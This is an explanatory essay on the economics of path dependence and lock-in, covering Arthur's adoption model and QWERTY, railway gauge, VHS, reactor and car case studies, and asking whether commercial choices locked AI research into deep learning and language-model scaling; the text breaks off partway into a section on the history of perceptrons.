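# Path dependence in AI development: did early commercial choices close off other research directions?

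## What is lock-in, and what would it mean for AI research?

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on its own history and not only on present conditions. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why some technologies, such as the QWERTY keyboard and the width of railway track, stay in use long after the reasons for choosing them have gone. Companies and investors have put very large sums into one way of building AI systems. They may have done so because it is the way that works, or they may have chosen it for short-term reasons, such as which product they could sell first, and stayed because the chips, software and trained people had come to suit it. If so, other approaches lost out without a fair trial, and it matters whether anyone can still take them up.

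The dominant approach is deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers give the network examples, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and use an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. They do not write the rules for recognising a face or continuing a sentence. Symbolic AI, the main older approach, manipulates explicit symbols and rules that people write or a program finds by search. A symbolic system for tax law would store the statutes as rules and derive an answer step by step, and a lawyer could read the derivation.

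Most current language models use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It relates every word in a passage to the others in parallel, which suits chips that do many calculations at once. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and use tools. LLMs tend to improve when developers increase the computation, data and parameters, a practice called scaling. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general models of their time, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

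Some researchers pursue alternatives to the present course of AI development, such as combining symbolic methods with neural networks or building world models, which are learned models that predict how an environment changes and that a system can use for planning. But most world models are themselves products of deep learning, so "the present course" is ambiguous. It can mean deep learning as a whole, transformers, or the business of scaling up language models and selling access to them. The business could be locked in even if deep learning is not, and people who argue about whether AI took a wrong turn do not always say which they mean.

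### What holds a technology in place

Lock-in occurs when a technology keeps its lead because each user or developer would be worse off switching than staying. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economist Paul David (1985) traced the QWERTY keyboard's continued dominance to three conditions that also apply to other technologies.

One source of lock-in is technical interrelatedness, which means that the parts of a system have to fit each other. In AI, these parts include chips, software libraries, datasets, standard tests and the habits of engineers. A group that wants to try an unusual design may find that the common libraries have no fast routine for it and that the chips run it badly. Researchers call the luck of suiting the available chips the hardware lottery. The unusual design then looks slow and expensive next to a transformer, partly because the existing chips and software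 don't suit it.

David's next condition is economies of scale in the use of a common technique, which later writers usually call increasing returns to adoption. The more people use a technology, the more valuable it becomes to the next adopter. In his survey of the subject, the economic historian Douglas Puffert identifies two sources of these returns. Producers learn with experience, which makes the product cheaper or better. Users also benefit directly from each other, as a railway does when its neighbours have the same gauge. Both have plausible counterparts in AI. A group that trains transformers produces tools, fixes and published recipes that the next group can use, and a student who learns to work with transformers can expect many employers to want the skill.

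The remaining condition is investment that is hard to reverse, in equipment or in human skill. Puffert calls the durability of equipment the most trivial form of path dependence, because it ends when the equipment wears out. None of the early railways' original gauge-specific equipment is still in service, but the gauge survives because replacement track must fit the existing wheels and replacement wheels must fit the existing track. Data centres are expensive, but AI chips age within years. If the money already spent on chips were the only thing keeping AI development on its present course, the choice would reopen with each generation of hardware. For lock-in to last longer, the investments must depend on one another, with new chips designed for the old software and new engineers trained on both.

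Together these conditions create a switching cost, which is the money, skill or time needed to move from one technology to another. The web essay *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995) divides this into the cost of obtaining the new technology and learning to use it, and the loss of whatever value the old technology had because so many others used it. The second part makes it especially unattractive to switch alone. A laboratory that switches while its competitors don't has to retrain its staff and also gives up the shared tools. Each laboratory might therefore refuse to switch, even if all of them might gain from switching together.

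### Arthur's model of competing technologies

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur turned this intuition into a small mathematical model. His later version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), became the standard reference. It has over 13,000 citations, according to the complexity researcher Scott Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

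Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time. Each has an old machine that has just died, so each must choose on the spot, and each keeps the choice for good. There are two types of adopter in equal numbers: R-types have a natural preference for A, and S-types for B. What an adopter gets is a fixed amount that reflects taste, plus an amount that grows with the number of people who chose the same technology earlier. For an S-type, technology A pays a + s × (earlier adoptions of A) and technology B pays b + s × (earlier adoptions of B), where b is larger than a and s measures the strength of the increasing returns. Puffert gives these figures, adapted from the 1989 article:

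| Earlier adoptions of the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-type choosing A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| R-type choosing B | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| S-type choosing A | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| S-type choosing B | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |

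An S-type who arrives when 80 people have chosen A and 60 have chosen B gets 16 from either, so she has no preference. If B had only 50 adopters, she would get 15 from it and 16 from A, and she would choose A against her own taste. The tipping point is a lead of 20, which is the difference in taste (2) divided by the gain per earlier adoption (0.1). Once A leads by more than 20, every later arrival of either type picks A, which widens the lead further. The same happens in reverse if B leads by more than 20.

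Before that point, the lead moves like a running count of coin tosses, up one when an R-type arrives and down one when an S-type does. Arthur calls the two tipping points absorbing barriers because the count will eventually cross one and cannot come back. With these symmetrical payoffs, each technology has an even chance, and even someone who knew every number in the table could not predict the winner. By a standard result on random walks, it takes an average of 20 × 20, or 400, adopters for the lead to reach 20 in either direction. If the increasing returns were four times as strong, the barriers would move in to 5 and the average would drop to 25 adopters. Lock-in comes early where feedback is strong and tastes differ little. It may also come early where a few adopters carry great weight. A frontier developer that assigns a thousand researchers to one approach moves the lead many steps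 at once.

In research, an adoption is a laboratory or doctoral student choosing what to work on, and the payoff is the result, publication or job they expect. Arthur's model extends to this case fairly easily, since he already treats the sequence of choices as a search in which adopters explore some variants of the two technologies and leave others untried. David has a version with graded tastes that fits students even better. He compares the process to drawing from an urn of coloured balls, where each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. Each draw makes that colour more likely next time without guaranteeing it. By the theorem David cites, if the increasing returns have no upper limit, one colour's share will approach 100%, but nobody can tell at the outset which colour it will be.

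Lock-in depends on returns that keep increasing. Arthur finds that when a technology becomes less attractive as more people use it, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out, adopters turn to whichever technology is behind. The market then divides predictably, and early accidents have no lasting effect. Two technologies can also share a market if their returns increase for a while and then level off. Evidence that AI developers benefit from each other's tools is therefore evidence of lock-in only if the benefit keeps growing fast enough to outweigh differences in what people want.

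*Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (David, 2000) defines a path-dependent process as one whose long-run distribution of outcomes depends on the process's own history. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) observed that the term had broadened to cover almost any process in which someone can claim to find increasing returns. The strict definition is the useful one for AI, because every technology is influenced somehow by its past.

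Nothing in the table above makes either outcome bad. Half the adopters like A better and half like B better, and whichever wins, half of them give up a little. To show that a market can settle on the worse technology, Arthur used different payoffs, this time the same for everybody:

| Earlier adoptions of the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
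| Anyone choosing A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Anyone choosing B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

B starts with a lower payoff but improves three times as fast. The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. That raises A's payoff slightly and leaves B's at 4, so each later adopter has even more reason to choose A. If everyone had chosen B instead, an adopter with 90 predecessors would get 31, compared with 19 if everyone had chosen A. If payoffs rise evenly between the columns, 61 adopters would get the same total from either technology. After 100 adopters, the total would be 1,885 for B and 1,495 for A, so the group ends up 390 units worse off with A even though each person made the best choice available at the time.

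People have this picture in mind when they say that AI research adopted the approach with the best early products and missed a slower one with a higher ceiling. But accident plays no part in this example, because A wins whatever the order of arrival. Arthur himself said that it is not path dependent in the strict sense, as his critics Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis point out. In the model with two tastes, history determines which of two equally good outcomes occurs, while the model with a slow starter produces a loss that history did not cause. The two can occur together, and Arthur says it is very easy to construct a locked-in market with low payoffs. But someone who holds that AI took a wrong turn by accident has to show both that the outcome could have been different and that it is worse than the alternative, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

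### Is a lock-in also a mistake?

Liebowitz and Margolis argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that economists had drifted from weak claims about path dependence to strong ones. They sorted path dependence into three degrees according to what went wrong.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects and is costly to leave, but the path is as good as any other. In second-degree path dependence, people choose sensibly given what they know, then learn that another path would have been better. In third-degree path dependence, the outcome is worse, and someone could have known this and remedied it at a cost below the gain. A case still counts as third-degree if the remedy is no longer available. Liebowitz and Margolis hold that only this third kind, remediable inefficiency, conflicts with the ordinary economic view that markets find efficient outcomes.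 They doubted that it happens often and said that nobody had documented a convincing case in a market.

The slow-starter payoffs illustrate Liebowitz and Margolis's argument. Suppose a company owned technology B and understood how B would improve. It could pay early adopters to choose B. The first would need 6 units to make up the difference between B's payoff of 4 and A's payoff of 10. Each adoption raises B's payoff by 0.3, so the next adopter would need 5.7 units, the one after that 5.4, and after 20 adoptions B would need no more subsidy. The payments would total 63 units, or 90 if payoffs rise only at each column and stay flat in between. This is a good investment given the extra 390 units that B yields over 100 adopters, provided that the owner can recover the money later through higher prices. They give the example of a landowner who offers cheap leases to the first firms in a district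 and raises rents when the district fills up. The owner of A can also offer inducements, but has less to gain in total and should lose a bidding war.

Arthur had excluded this by assumption. His technologies are open to all, with no owner to promote them, and his adopters cannot wait. Liebowitz and Margolis think that his result depends mostly on these assumptions. They argue that if payoffs rise with every adoption, no one will go first unless someone pays them to, and whoever pays has a reason to pick the right technology. They add that where early adopters also benefit from later ones, as users of a shared standard do, people who know the payoffs and expect more than thirty adopters can all choose B. That outcome is stable but not guaranteed, because everyone choosing A is also stable. A person who expects 90 others to choose A would get only 4 by choosing B alone. In his 1989 article,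 Arthur finds that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in worse.

The same payoffs show how much the size of the subsidy depends on timing. If 90 people adopt A before B's owner appears, A pays 19, so the first subsidy must be 15, and B needs 50 subsidised adopters before it can attract others without a subsidy. The total subsidy rises from 63 units to 382.5, although B itself has not changed. The switch also now benefits the newcomers as a group only if more than 151 of them are still to come, because they give up a well-developed A to start B from nothing. A correction that was cheap and clearly worthwhile at the start can become expensive and then pointless, and people who look only at the later stage will conclude, correctly, that staying with A is efficient. Arthur's lesson for governments, based on the barriers in his model, is that after lock-in a small subsidy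 to the losing technology changes nobody's choice, while a large one can move the whole market to it and drive out the former leader.

To decide on the subsidy, the owner of B would have to know B's payoffs, and nobody knows those for a new technology. Defenders of path dependence had partly seen this before Liebowitz and Margolis published their critique. Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in a 1994 foreword to Arthur's collected papers that the model applies where "expectations are based on limited information", as Puffert reports. David had made a related point in 1987, that lock-in can happen too fast for anyone to learn what the different paths would pay. Puffert, answering the critique directly, applies this to the slow-starter payoffs. A may win because buyers and suppliers wrongly believe that it will go on paying more. In that case nobody spends the 63 units, because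 the payoffs in the lower row of the table are unknown.

Liebowitz and Margolis answer that this is second-degree path dependence and not an inefficiency in any meaningful sense. The two sides agree on most of the facts here and differ over what deserves attention. David objects that third-degree path dependence is almost empty by definition, because if everyone would gain from a move even after paying all the costs of arranging it, rational people would already have moved. He adds that the costs of escaping a bad outcome are real and that better choices at the beginning might have avoided them. He also notes that governments can sometimes arrange a change that private parties cannot.

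Both positions have merit. Liebowitz and Margolis's standard is the right one for anyone proposing that a government or foundation now fund a different kind of AI, because it requires them to say what the remedy would cost and how they know it would work. But it is a poor guide to how much may have been lost, since an unforeseeable loss can be larger than a foreseeable one.

In AI research, the dispute depends on how much money investors have and whether they can keep the proceeds. Investors who pay for data centres could afford many subsidies of the kind that Liebowitz and Margolis describe, so if they leave a direction alone, the likelier explanations are that they expect little of it or that they could not keep the proceeds. Unlike the landowner in the example, who owns the land, a company that pays for the unrewarding early years of a new method may find that rivals copy it as soon as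 it works, unless secrecy or a patent protects it.

The value of an untried research direction is very uncertain. Robin Cowan, whose model Liebowitz and Margolis discuss, studied a choice between technologies of unknown merit in which each trial improves a technology and also helps people learn how good it is. A direction that gets few trials therefore stays undeveloped, and its merit stays unknown. This makes it easy to believe in neglected directions and hard to test the belief. Liebowitz and Margolis call such arguments "hypothetical path dependence" and give the example of electric cars, where a century of investment might or might not have produced far better batteries. They point out that such a claim cannot be refuted, because nobody knows what people would have learned from research they did not do. The same is true of the claim that symbolic AI would be flourishing today if it had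 received the money that went to language models, and of the reply that it would have failed regardless.

### Four claims about a neglected direction

When people say that commerce "closed off" a research direction, they may mean that it came later than it would have, that it became more expensive to pursue, that it lost its researchers, or that nobody can now take it up at reasonable cost. These claims differ greatly in strength, and each needs its own evidence. All of them also require a comparison with a world in which the money went elsewhere. David warns that such comparisons get harder as a technology spreads through the economy, because the alternative world then differs from the actual one in so many respects.

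The weakest claim is that a direction was delayed. This is nearly always true to some extent, since money spent on one direction is not available for another. For the claim to be informative, a critic has to estimate the length of the delay and show that a lack of attention caused it. If a method was impractical for ten years until chips got faster, product strategy did not cause the delay. Commercial demand for AI may even have sped up some rival approaches, because it has paid for chips, software and training data that they can use as well. Good evidence of a delay caused by neglect would be a result that came years after every technical ingredient was available, or a country or institute that funded the direction steadily and got there first.

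A research direction has become costlier if the same amount of progress takes more money or labour than it used to. The evidence would be what a team must pay for researchers and computing time, and how much extra engineering it needs because the standard tools do not fit. This is different from the cost of catching up with a competitor that has improved. In the slow-starter example, the subsidy rose sixfold because B had to match A's rising performance, while B's own starting payoff stayed at 4. Many complaints about the cost of alternatives to language models may be of this second kind. The alternative may cost what it always did, but a result that would have impressed people ten years ago now looks feeble beside a commercial product. That makes it harder to raise money, but it does not mean that commerce made the research itself harder, and a funder who cares about the long run can ignore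 next year's comparison.

It is easier to measure whether a direction was starved of people, at least on the surface, by counting papers, doctoral students, job advertisements and moves from universities to companies. The counts have to be absolute numbers as well as shares, because in a fast-growing field a direction can lose half its share and still have more researchers than before. They also don't show why people left. Researchers may have followed salaries and computing power, in which case commercial choices starved the direction, or they may have tried the approach for years and stopped believing in it, and the counts would look the same. Surveys of those who moved would help to distinguish these explanations, as would sudden changes in pay or access to computing that were unrelated to how well the approach was working. A shortage of researchers can also continue after its original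 cause is gone. David counts skill among the investments that are hard to reverse, and when the last people who know a method well retire without students, the next group has to learn it again from papers.

Foreclosure is by far the strongest claim. A direction is foreclosed only if it can no longer be taken up at reasonable cost. Evidence for this would be a serious attempt that failed because the dominant approach had displaced something the attempt needed, such as chips that no manufacturer would now make at a price the team could pay, or lost know-how that nobody could rebuild. Low funding and a small number of researchers are not enough, because a single well-funded team could change both within a few years. One group that picked the direction up again on an affordable budget and made progress would be enough to refute the claim. Even a firm lock-in need not amount to foreclosure. In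 David's account, a system that has settled into one state can leave it when something from outside changes the conditions. His example is microwave transmission, which from the 1950s undermined the rules that had protected the American telephone monopoly. Similarly, a research direction that is not worth pursuing for any laboratory at today's prices may become worthwhile after the next change in hardware.

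## What do keyboards, railways, reactors and cars show?

People who argue about lock-in rely on a few historical cases, most often the QWERTY keyboard, the width of railway track, the VHS video recorder, the light-water nuclear reactor and the petrol car. In each case one technology pulled ahead of its rivals and stayed ahead for decades. It is seldom clear that a better technology lost. Some of the winners eventually lost their lead, and for AI it matters how that happened as well as how they gained it.

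### The QWERTY keyboard

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, worked out the QWERTY layout between 1867 and 1873. Each key on his machine swung a metal typebar up to the paper, and typebars tended to jam if the typist struck them in quick succession. Sholes started with an alphabetical keyboard and rearranged it by trial and error to reduce the jams. The arms manufacturer Remington took over production in 1873, but David stresses that the layout's position was still insecure. Americans had at most about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival inventors were designing typewriters with no typebars to jam. Some of these had the "Ideal" keyboard, which put DHIATENSOR, ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words, in the home row.

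David credits QWERTY's lead to the teaching of typing. Touch typing came in the late 1880s, and schools and manuals taught it first on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. This made it easier for offices with QWERTY machines to find trained typists, and for students who learned QWERTY to find jobs. Few employers would pay to train typists on another layout, since the typists could take the skill to another firm. Changing keyboards was cheaper than retraining typists, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option, just as better engineering was removing the reason for the layout.

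Whether QWERTY beat a better keyboard is a separate question, and most of that argument concerns a later rival, which August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work, and he quoted an Apple advertisement that promised typing 20–40% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis reexamined the evidence in 1990 and showed that the experiments behind the large claims were dubious. *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in the magazine *Reason*, brought their criticism to a wider public and treats the keyboard story as a myth people use against free markets. Kay's *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis preferred put the Dvorak advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Puffert cites an estimate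 of about 10% by the ergonomist Donald Norman.

Whether a typist should switch depends on how much faster the new keyboard is. If retraining takes 100 hours, a typist who becomes 30% faster recovers that time after about 330 hours at the new keyboard, while one who becomes 5% faster needs 2,000 hours, or more than a year of full-time typing. If the gain is only 5%, most people who already type are right not to switch, and Puffert accepts this part of Liebowitz and Margolis's case.

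But the small advantage does not show that QWERTY won on merit. Kay points out that in an ordinary market an advantage of even 2–6% should be enough to displace a rival. Beginners could gain this advantage without having to unlearn another layout, but they still learn QWERTY because QWERTY keyboards are everywhere. They lose only a little by doing so.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that typewriter makers could have trained typists themselves, in which case no keyboard would have been at a disadvantage. They gave no evidence that makers did so in the years when QWERTY took over. Puffert thinks the early history depends on this unexamined point, and he seems to be right.

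Kay himself studied whether the layout was an accident. He calculated that if the letters had been placed at random, the odds of all seven different letters of "typewriter" landing in the top row of letters would be about 1 in 5,000. That makes pure chance very unlikely, but a design with some other purpose could still have happened to put them there. The 44 typebars hung in a circle and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam, so preventing jams depended on the spacing of letters in the circle rather than on the keyboard. Kay concluded that Sholes had come about as close to the best solution as anyone could have with the resources of 1873, for a problem that soon disappeared. In 2011 he took this as strong support for David and Arthur.

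Kay's emphasis later changed. *QWERTY and the Search for Optimality* (Kay, 2013) presents the layout as creative design "rather than an accident of history", and *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) extends the argument to the French AZERTY and German QWERTZ keyboards, which he considers efficient adaptations to local needs. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) adds that earlier writers had ignored the inventors' competitive and patent strategies. If this is right, a rerun of the 1870s would probably produce something like QWERTY again. But the layout would not necessarily win again in the 1890s, when jamming mattered less and typing schools mattered more. Path dependence requires only that a design outlast the constraints it was made for, however well it met them.

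### Railway gauge

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is the clearest accident among the five cases. Over half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. George Stephenson, the English engineer, had worked with that gauge on coal tramways near Newcastle and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for early railways in Europe and North America. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert argues that if they had won, or if Stephenson had trained at almost any other mine, the worldwide history of gauge would have been different.

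Most engineers have thought a gauge broader than Stephenson's would be better, and many still do, but they don't think the gain would justify the cost of conversion. Using different gauges caused a greater loss. From the late 1830s, some builders chose broad gauges because locomotive makers were struggling to fit more powerful engines into Stephenson's width, though designers soon found ways around most of that problem. From the 1860s, others chose narrow gauges, which allowed sharper curves in rough country. By the 1870s, North America had six gauges in wide use, and passengers and goods had to change trains wherever two of them met.

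Many railways did eventually adopt a common gauge. In North America, a continental standard emerged quickly once long-distance traffic grew, because large companies had come to own connected systems and independent lines cooperated. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its own gauge for more than fifty years before giving it up in 1892. But Australia and Argentina each still have three regional gauges, and Spain has not converted to France's gauge because of the estimated $5 billion cost.

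All the successful conversions were to a gauge that was already common, and Puffert finds that the surviving gauge was always one of the earliest. A railway that converts to its neighbours' gauge can carry through traffic at once, but it loses that connection if it converts to a technically better gauge that they don't use. Railways could therefore reduce the variety of gauges but not correct Stephenson's original choice. Puffert does not blame the losses on market failure, because the early builders could not have known how the networks would grow.

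### VHS and Betamax

Arthur illustrated lock-in with Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS, incompatible systems for recording television at home that competed from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. Rental shops stocked more films for the system with more users, and new buyers chose the system with more films. Arthur added tentatively that if Betamax had the better picture, as many people believed, the market had not made the best choice.

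In Puffert's summary, a closer study by Michael Cusumano and colleagues in 1992 confirmed that film rental completed Betamax's defeat, but found that rental became important only after VHS had a strong lead. They traced that lead to three decisions. JVC shared its system with several large manufacturers while Sony proceeded without major partners, the VHS group quickly built large factory capacity, and JVC chose a longer playing time while Sony chose a smaller cassette. Early Betamax tapes could not hold a whole American football game. Manufacturers and distributors then moved to VHS partly because they saw others doing so and expected it to become the standard.

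Liebowitz and Margolis argue instead that VHS won on merit, because buyers wanted long recordings and VHS provided them. They also presented substantial evidence that Betamax was not the better system for home users. Both sides agree that playing time mattered, but they disagree about whether it gave VHS only a temporary advantage that feedback then made permanent. Liebowitz argued in 2002 that the advantage was lasting, because the larger VHS cassette also allowed a higher tape speed, and so a better picture, for any given playing time.

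The idea that the market picked the worse video recorder has not held up, though early strategy may have tipped the contest. Either way, buyers abandoned tape for discs about 25 years after the contest began. This time, the electronics companies had agreed on a common DVD format before the launch. Although the new format could not play old tapes, it offered enough new benefits that people were willing to start a second collection.

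### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use ordinary water, known as light water, to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The main early rivals either used graphite to slow the neutrons and gas to cool the fuel, or used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. The article attributes the later choice of light water largely to factors outside the technology.

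Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the dominance of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy, which adopted the design early for submarines and developed it heavily. A submarine needs a compact reactor, and cheap electricity is secondary. During the Cold War, the American government also wanted to show the world a peaceful use of nuclear power quickly, and the submarine reactor was already available. Puffert, summarising Cowan, writes that this political goal outweighed the search for the most efficient design. Engineers learned from each light-water plant how to build the next, so each new customer had a good reason to choose light water again.

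Cowan writes that people consider light-water reactors inferior, and he gives scientific and engineering grounds for thinking that other designs might have overtaken them with equal development. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, because no rival has had equal development. Britain built its first commercial stations with gas-cooled reactors, and Canada has built heavy-water reactors for decades, so it remained possible to pursue both designs. However, both needed government backing, and neither has displaced light water on the world market.

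Light water reactors have been dominant for roughly sixty years, even though reactors don't have to be compatible with each other. A French power company gains nothing directly when a Japanese one picks the same design. Accumulated engineering experience seems to have been enough to keep light water dominant.

### Petrol and electric cars

Around 1900 Americans could buy petrol, steam and electric cars. The usual explanation for petrol's success is that it was more practical. A tank of petrol held far more energy than a battery of the same weight, drivers could refill it in minutes in places that had no electricity supply, and from 1912 the electric starter replaced the hand crank. On this account, petrol won because it suited most buyers better, and mass production, filling stations and mechanics then widened its lead. Liebowitz and Margolis use the claim that batteries would have caught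 up with equal investment as an example of one that nobody can test.

Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up about a fifth of new cars sold worldwide in 2024. The lithium-ion batteries that made this possible were first commercialized in portable electronics, and government subsidies and emission rules helped create early demand for the cars.

Car makers also provide the best statistical evidence on whether companies keep inventing in the same fields as before. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) uses patents on "clean" vehicles (electric, hybrid and hydrogen) and "dirty" ones (the internal combustion engine, including improvements to its fuel efficiency). To exclude trivial patents, it counts only inventions patented at all three main offices, in the United States, Europe and Japan. That left 6,419 clean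 and 18,652 dirty inventions between 1978 and 2005, from 3,423 companies and individuals.

They then estimated how many clean patents a firm files in a year, given the situation the year before. Their equation amounts to this:

expected clean patents = (fuel price)^a × (firm's own clean patents so far)^b × (firm's own dirty patents so far)^c × (clean patents in its inventors' countries)^d × (dirty patents in its inventors' countries)^e × other factors

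A matching equation covers dirty patents. The exponents measure how strongly each factor matters. If b were 0.3, for example, a firm with twice as many past clean patents would file about 23% more new ones, other things being equal. Path dependence here means that past clean work raises new clean work more than it raises new dirty work, and the reverse for past dirty work. The other factors include a constant for each year and a constant for each firm, the latter so that a permanently inventive company does not distort the result.

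A fuel price rise in one country affects some firms more than others, so Aghion and colleagues gave each firm its own fuel price, an average across countries weighted towards the markets where it had filed more patents. A rise in American fuel tax then counts for more at a company that sells mainly in America. This let them compare firms with different exposure to fuel prices in the same year.

The patent data showed both kinds of path dependence. Firms that had filed clean patents went on to file more of them, and the same was true of dirty patents. Firms also followed the other inventors in the countries where their own inventors worked. The proposed mechanism is market size. A company that is already good at petrol engines sells many of them, so each further improvement pays off on more cars, and this outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

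But Aghion and colleagues also found that firms facing higher fuel prices shifted from dirty to clean inventions, so financial incentives could weaken their tendency to build on what they already knew. That tendency is not in itself a mistake. The case for a carbon tax rests on it together with the pollution that companies don't pay for.

This evidence is stronger than any single story because it covers thousands of patent holders who weren't selected for being stuck. But a company that gradually came to believe in electric cars would also follow clean patents with more clean patents, even with no switching costs. And an industry can change while its existing firms stay on their paths, because newcomers can make the change.

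### When does lock-in end?

The loss is better documented for British railways, which carried coal in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the wagons as early as 1915. Puffert reports Peter Scott's finding that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year. Scott also showed that few coal users benefited from small deliveries, although another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as a cheap way to make them. The collieries owned many of the wagons, and regulations obliged the railways either to carry them or to pay heavy compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. They were replaced only after the government nationalised the coal and railway industries following the Second World War.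 Puffert considers this close to remediable inefficiency, depending on what it would have cost to change the rules sooner.

| Technology | What made leaving costly | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | Typists' skills and shared keyboards | No escape in about 130 years |
| Stephenson's gauge | Track, trains and neighbouring lines had to match | No escape in almost 200 years |
| Minority gauges | Cost of rebuilding track and trains | Many conversions to a common gauge, sometimes after 50 years or more |
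| Small coal wagons | Divided ownership and compensation rules | Replacement after nationalisation, at least 30 years after Veblen's criticism |
| VHS | Film collections and rental stock | Buyers moved to discs after about 25 years |
| Light-water reactors | Engineering experience with one design | Still dominant after about 60 years |
| Petrol cars | Filling stations, factories and firms' expertise | Electric cars at about a fifth of new sales after roughly a century |

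QWERTY and Stephenson's gauge are the two technologies that nobody has left. In both cases, the gain from leaving is small and comes only if many independent people or companies move together. Where people did escape, at least one of these conditions was missing. The large North American railway systems could convert many lines under one management, and nationalisation did something similar for coal wagons. Discs offered buyers so much that they didn't need to wait for anyone else. Electric cars became attractive when batteries improved and governments changed the incentives. Puffert mentions a smaller example from farming, where new pests and growing resistance to pesticides have sometimes broken a district's dependence on chemical pest control.

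Light-water reactors fit this pattern less well. A utility could adopt another design without waiting for its neighbours, and the gain might be large, but somebody would have to pay for a series of expensive plants to find out.

Economists discuss these technologies because they looked like lock-in, while standards that users soon dropped rarely get case studies. The list therefore can't show how common lock-in is. David acknowledged this about QWERTY, which he offered as an illustration that "does not establish how much of the world works this way". The same selection weakens the comparison above. Testing whether accumulated experience causes lock-in would require technologies that had as much of it as light-water reactors but still lost their lead, and these rarely appear in the literature. Liebowitz and Margolis have collected some cases of superior software that won its market easily,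 but they were looking for counterexamples, so their list has the opposite bias. The patent study avoids this problem for car makers, but it measures the persistence of firms rather than the lock-in of a technology.

### How similar is AI?

QWERTY and the standard gauge lasted mainly because separate parties needed to stay compatible with one another, and that need is largely missing from AI. People who use different chatbots can still exchange documents, and they address any chatbot in ordinary language, so a company can replace the underlying system without retraining its customers. One laboratory's model does not have to work with another's. The parts within a laboratory do have to match, but one company controls most of them and can decide to change them. In this respect a frontier developer is more like a railway that owns all its track and trains and exchanges little traffic with other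 lines. Like the typists' employers, though, it can lose the people it trains to a competitor.

VHS is a better comparison for how expectations work. Distributors backed the system they thought others would back, and investors and software companies may choose among AI approaches in the same way. They are less locked in afterwards, though. A VHS film was useless on a Betamax machine, but a program that sends text to one company's language model can usually send it to another's after some adjustment and testing. This compatibility makes it easier to change suppliers, but it helps a different approach only if the new system can do the same job through the same kind of interface. A planner for robots, for instance, might not be able to.

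Reactors are probably the closest of the five cases to AI. Light water reactors kept their lead through engineering experience that rival designs never had the chance to accumulate, even though users didn't need compatible reactors. Their first major customer also wanted something that later customers did not. Both conditions could exist in AI, where the first profitable product might set the direction for research with other aims. The main difference is that trials can cost much less in AI. Finding out what a reactor design costs to run requires building a nearly full-sized plant, whereas a researcher can test a new type of neural network on a small scale and ask for more money if it does well. Small trials are less informative about methods that work only at large scale, so the reactor comparison fits those methods better.

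Like car makers, AI companies choose each year where to direct their research, and a company with years of experience in one kind of model has the same incentive to keep improving it. If AI companies behave as the car makers did, their direction will persist but will also respond to prices and regulation. The return of the electric car is also evidence that long neglect doesn't necessarily close off a technology. However, that return took about a century and depended on a kind of battery that didn't exist in 1910.

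## Has AI research been steered by accident before?

Neural networks now dominate AI, but from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s most American AI researchers considered them a failure and worked on symbolic AI. Symbolic AI had a commercial boom in the 1980s, which included special computers, but the boom collapsed within about ten years.

### Neural networks after "Perceptrons"

Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. His Mark I machine had a 20 × 20 grid of inputs, 512 intermediate units and 8 output units. Training changed only the weights on the connections to the output units. Each output unit multiplied its inputs by these weights, added the results and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of these weights could sort a set of patterns correctly, his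 training procedure would find one after a finite number of corrections.

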